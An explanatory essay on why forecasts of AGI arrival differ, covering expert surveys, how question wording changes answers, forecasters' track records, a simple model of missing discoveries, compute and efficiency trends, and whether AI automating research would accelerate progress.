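Two engineers can agree that cars could learn to drive through a Denver winter and still disagree about whether it will take three years or thirty. Forecasts of when machines will be able to do all human work differ at least as much, although few forecasters think it is impossible. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that when the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026, only four thought AGI could never exist. Twenty-two percent thought it already existed, another 24 percent expected it within two years, and 19 percent expected it in three to five. Most of the rest presumably expected it to take longer.

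### What AI researchers predicted

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey, conducted in October 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues in 2022. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of this by 2027. Another group estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation.

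Surveys in 2016 and 2022 had asked the same two questions. So did a newer one, which researchers answered in December 2024 but which came out only in September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50 percent:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
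| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap makes little sense, since machines that can do every task can do every job. Slow adoption by employers can't explain it, because in 2023 respondents to both questions were told to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they mention one possibility. People asked about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made full automation look harder.

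Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. For the question about every task, half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers put a 50 percent chance at 17 years, and the second group's put it at 34. Nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate, so the researchers gave both equal weight. A good part of the disagreement about dates can therefore come from how the question is asked rather than from different views about AI.

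The journal version of the study, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, also compares forecasts for four occupations, including truck driving. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, but the date for truck driving hardly moved, shifting by less than two months in one comparison. It was also later than in the 2016 survey. Ford and Tesla had since missed their dates for driverless cars, so it was reasonable to expect truck driving to take longer. But the respondents seem to have treated driving as a special case rather than as a reason to expect delays in other work.

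They also misjudged the order of events. More of them named a job in computing or mathematics as one of the last to be automated than a job in any other field, yet software is now where AI scores highest on tests of real work. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a famous open problem in mathematics, which they put at around 2050. The survey's question ruled out further human help, so the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and a mathematician may not strictly count, but it is hard to believe that AI will take another 24 years to solve such a problem alone.

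### The newest panels and their record

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts who regularly answer more precise questions. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

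In spring 2026, the typical expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Assuming that happens, the typical expert gave a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The median date among superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, was 2047.

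The panel's 2050 date is conditional, though it is easy to quote without the condition. Multiplying by the condition's 80 percent probability gives a 40 percent chance by 2050 and a 60 percent chance by 2065, so the overall forecast reaches even odds around 2057. That is later than the 2042 date in the researchers' survey, even though the panel's definition excludes all physical work and the survey's includes it.

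Other forecasters give much earlier dates for easier or vaguer targets. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* ends with the prediction "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction properly. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave 2028, but for an AI that can take over the coding at an AI company, so his date doesn't contradict the panel's 2050.

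Definitions explain only part of the spread, because experts also disagree when they answer the same question. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each expert's own uncertainty accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half. For instance, they asked the panel in 2025 how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median answer was 60 percent, but Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave 81 percent or more and another quarter gave 30 percent or less. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled the question in 2026.

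Experts have underestimated progress on benchmarks too. In late 2025, the panel's typical expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent shortly after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set has only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three of the 15. In spring 2026, the experts expected the length of software task that AI can complete 80 percent of the time to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before that survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

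Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace, as did Todd himself in his forecasts from March 2025. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts of a group made up mostly of junior AI professionals were largely right on benchmarks related to AI research.

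These results are about the near future and computer work, so they don't show that long-range forecasts are too slow. Musk's and Ford's forecasts for driverless cars were years too early. Well-known forecasters also change direction often. The forecasting company FutureSearch found that most of those it tracked moved their dates for AGI earlier between 2023 and 2025, and that many moved them later over the following year. Then everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again.

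### How a few missing discoveries can mean decades

Forecasts calculated from explicit models differ even more than those based on judgement. Grace and colleagues list median dates of 2052 for a model that uses biological brains as a yardstick, 2064 for one about emulating a whole brain, and after 3000 for one based on how many insights are still missing.

A simple model shows why counting insights gives such uncertain dates. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose AI needs *k* more discoveries before it can do some kind of work, that each has to come before researchers can start on the next, and that they make them at random at an average rate of λ a year. The chance that they have made all *k* within *t* years is

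1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!],

and the average wait is k/λ years. If λ is 0.2, a discovery takes five years on average, so one takes 5 years and four take 20.

Researchers may also be able to look for all four at once. The first success would then come after 5/4 years on average, the next after another 5/3, then 5/2, then 5. These add up to about 10 years, half the wait when searching for them one at a time.

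| What is missing | Years until a 10% chance | Years until a 50% chance | Years until a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery | 0.5 | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| Four, one after another | 9 | 18 | 33 |
| Four, all at once | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| One or four in a row, at an unknown rate | 1 | 9 | 43 |
| The same, with a 20% chance of "never" | 1 | 13 | No date |

In the fourth row, the forecaster does not know whether one discovery is missing or four, or whether discoveries come at a rate of 0.1 or 0.4 a year, and considers all four combinations equally likely. Someone sure that one is missing and the rate is 0.4 would have a median of less than two years, while someone sure that four are missing and the rate is 0.1 would have a median of 37 years. They could still agree on everything AI can do today and agree that no ceiling exists. A forecaster who is unsure has to spread the probability from about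 one year to more than 40.

Adding a 20 percent chance of "never" moves the median only from 9 years to 13, but the cumulative probability can no longer reach 90 percent. So a fairly small chance of "never" changes the late end of a forecast much more than the early end.

The model leaves out the work that follows a discovery. After driverless cars could give an impressive demonstration, their reliability still had to double about ten times, and a robot plumber's may have to do the same. If that takes ten years, every date in the table for such a robot moves ten years later.

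Researchers can think that AGI requires a fundamental discovery and still expect it soon. In the Cybernews survey, 52 percent thought that it requires one, while 66 percent thought that AGI already existed or would within five years, so at least 18 percent held both views. If such discoveries come at a rate of 0.2 a year, there is a 63 percent chance of one within five years. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76 percent of the 475 researchers in a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This implies that they think at least one more discovery is needed (*k* ≥ 1), but it doesn't show how long they expect to wait.

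### Chips, algorithms, power and data

Nobody can measure the rate of future discoveries directly, but the resources researchers use are easier to measure. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is growth of 2.5 times a year, much slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023.

Developers also learn to do more with the same chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to about a sixth each year. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed more than anything else to models' recent gains in ability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and he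 thinks outsiders have usually overestimated such figures. Kaplan knows Anthropic's models better than outsiders do, but other companies may rely more on computing power.

If a developer's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and its efficiency sixfold, together they are worth 15 times as much computation each year. If both slow to 1.5-fold, they are worth only 2.25 times as much. The difference matters more for harder tasks:

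| Extra computation the task needs | Wait at 15 times a year | Wait at 2.25 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand times today's | 2.6 years | 8.5 years |
| A billion times today's | 7.7 years | 26 years |

Unfortunately nobody knows which row a given task belongs in, and extra computation won't be enough if the task also needs a new idea.

Chips matter for finding new ideas too, because researchers test ideas by training models. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The researchers in the 2023 survey broadly agreed. They estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each input. Their estimates were largest for the falling cost of computing and smallest for researchers' effort and progress in algorithms. Grace and colleagues caution that the estimates were fairly close together and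 that some respondents may have misunderstood the question.

Electricity supply may slow the growth in chips. The world's hyperscale data centres, each of which uses as much electricity as 100,000 homes or more, had a total capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's typical expert expects 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, or growth of about 17 percent a year. If the computing power sold each quarter grew 2.5-fold a year, it would increase about a hundredfold in five years, while power capacity would little more than double. More efficient chips and a larger share of data centres for AI can make up some of the difference. If they don't make up enough, either the growth in chips will slow a good deal or the experts' electricity forecast is too low.

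The National Academies committee listed ever larger and more diverse datasets among its reasons to expect rapid progress, while the survey that Voss describes mentions a shortage of high-quality training data as an obstacle. Both could be right about different tasks, since developers can generate mathematical problems but not the results of hiring decisions. A shortage of data could therefore delay AI that can do a manager's job for a long time without delaying AI that can do mathematics.

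### Will AI speed up its own development?

The largest disagreement about the rate is over what happens as AI does more of the research on AI. If better systems find the next improvement sooner, progress could accelerate. In the 2023 survey, 299 researchers judged an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Their answers varied widely, though more of them doubted the argument than accepted it:

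| Chance that the argument is broadly right | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 23% |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives these figures. Forecasts still differ despite the experience gained since then. In the Cybernews survey, 26 percent of respondents thought AI could already speed up its own development, 21 percent expected this within two years, and 35 percent thought it would take 3 to 25 years.

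In the model of discoveries, the wait depends heavily on whether each discovery makes the next one easier or harder to find. Four discoveries in a row take 20 years on average if the rate stays at 0.2 a year. If each discovery helps AI find the next one and so doubles the rate, the average wait falls to 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.6, or about 9 years. If each discovery is instead twice as hard to find as the last, the average wait is 5 + 10 + 20 + 40 = 75 years.

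People who expect acceleration can point to how quickly AI is taking over research work. For example, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October 2026. Agents are also easy to copy, so a company that can run thousands of them can search for several discoveries at once. In the model, this halves the wait even if no agent is better than a human researcher.

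People who expect bottlenecks reply that research takes more than thinking and coding. Suppose agents do those parts *s* times as fast as people, while experiments on new models take as long as before. If experiments used to take up a share *w* of a project's time, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / [w + (1 − w)/s].

With agents that work 100 times as fast, a project that used to spend half its time on experiments goes only about twice as fast, and one that spent a tenth of its time on them goes about nine times as fast. No agent could make the second project go more than ten times as fast without running fewer or shorter experiments. Agents might well find a way to do that, for example by testing ideas on smaller models first.

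METR (2025) ran a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute to find out where experts disagree about the future of AI. Some expect automating AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt the effect would be so dramatic. METR notes that even with measurements of how well AI does research, people can still disagree widely about what will follow.

The pace of discovery also depends on which parts of research AI takes over. When Owen and Bye asked leading models to invent a training technique, the best attempt fell far short of a human one. If agents can do everything in a research project except come up with the important idea, discovery may speed up much less than the amount of code they write would suggest.

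Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, thinks progress could stall but will more likely continue. Landymore reports in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that Bengio told The Guardian there is "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall," meaning an unforeseen difficulty with no quick solution, but called this "an unlikely scenario." Bengio also warned that a wall could cause a financial crash, because many investors expect steady progress. A crash would leave companies with less money for chips, so a short stall could turn into a long one. The National Academies committee mentions less dramatic things that could slow progress, including regulation, a lack of public trust, and companies' decisions to limit access to their models.

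History can be read to support either side. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every technology eventually levels off, but argues that a new one always takes over, so overall progress stays exponential. More than a century ago, the historian Henry Adams reasoned similarly, extrapolating from the growth in coal production to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini, who describe both men's arguments, think that disagreements about AGI are mostly about how technology develops over long periods rather than about the technology itself. That seems right about forecasts for 2100, but more of the disagreement about the next ten years is about things people can measure.

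### What should narrow a forecast?

New evidence should change a forecast if it helps us estimate how many discoveries are missing, how fast they come, or how much engineering has to follow them.

Researchers can learn how many discoveries are missing by checking whether existing designs acquire abilities that critics say require a new one. For example, forecasters who thought a built-in world model was a missing discovery for tasks like those in ARC-AGI-3 should have stopped counting it after GPT-6 Astra's results. Continual learning and coming up with original research ideas would be good abilities to test next. If models improve steadily on both while their basic design stays the same, fewer discoveries remain than many people think. If scores stay flat for several generations while computing power keeps growing, at least one discovery is probably missing.

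The time spent waiting for a discovery is also evidence about the rate of discovery. Suppose a forecaster thinks that discoveries come at either 0.1 or 0.4 a year and considers both rates equally likely. If five years pass without one, the probability of the slower rate rises from 50 percent to 82. If one comes within the first year, the probability of the faster rate rises to 78 percent. A single disappointing or impressive product should count for much less, but the launch of GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 revived talk that AI progress had hit a wall, and Google's Gemini 3 restored some of the lost confidence that November.

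The dispute over acceleration should become easier to settle as agents do more of the research. If they took over most of it and algorithmic efficiency still grew only about sixfold a year, something else would have to be holding research back. If it grew 20- or 30-fold a year instead, the case for acceleration would be much stronger. The hours that researchers save and the share of code that AI writes can't distinguish between these possibilities, because both could rise a lot without discoveries coming any faster.

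A forecaster's record is useful too, but mainly for the same kind of task. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to find out which members of its panel have been most accurate and what they expect next. Someone who has predicted benchmark scores well is well qualified to forecast AI's progress in software, where developers can test a change within hours. That record is less relevant to work in people's homes, where every house is different and a mistake can flood the kitchen. The slow spread of driverless taxis and trucks is a better guide to when robot plumbers will arrive than how early AI proved the Riemann hypothesis.
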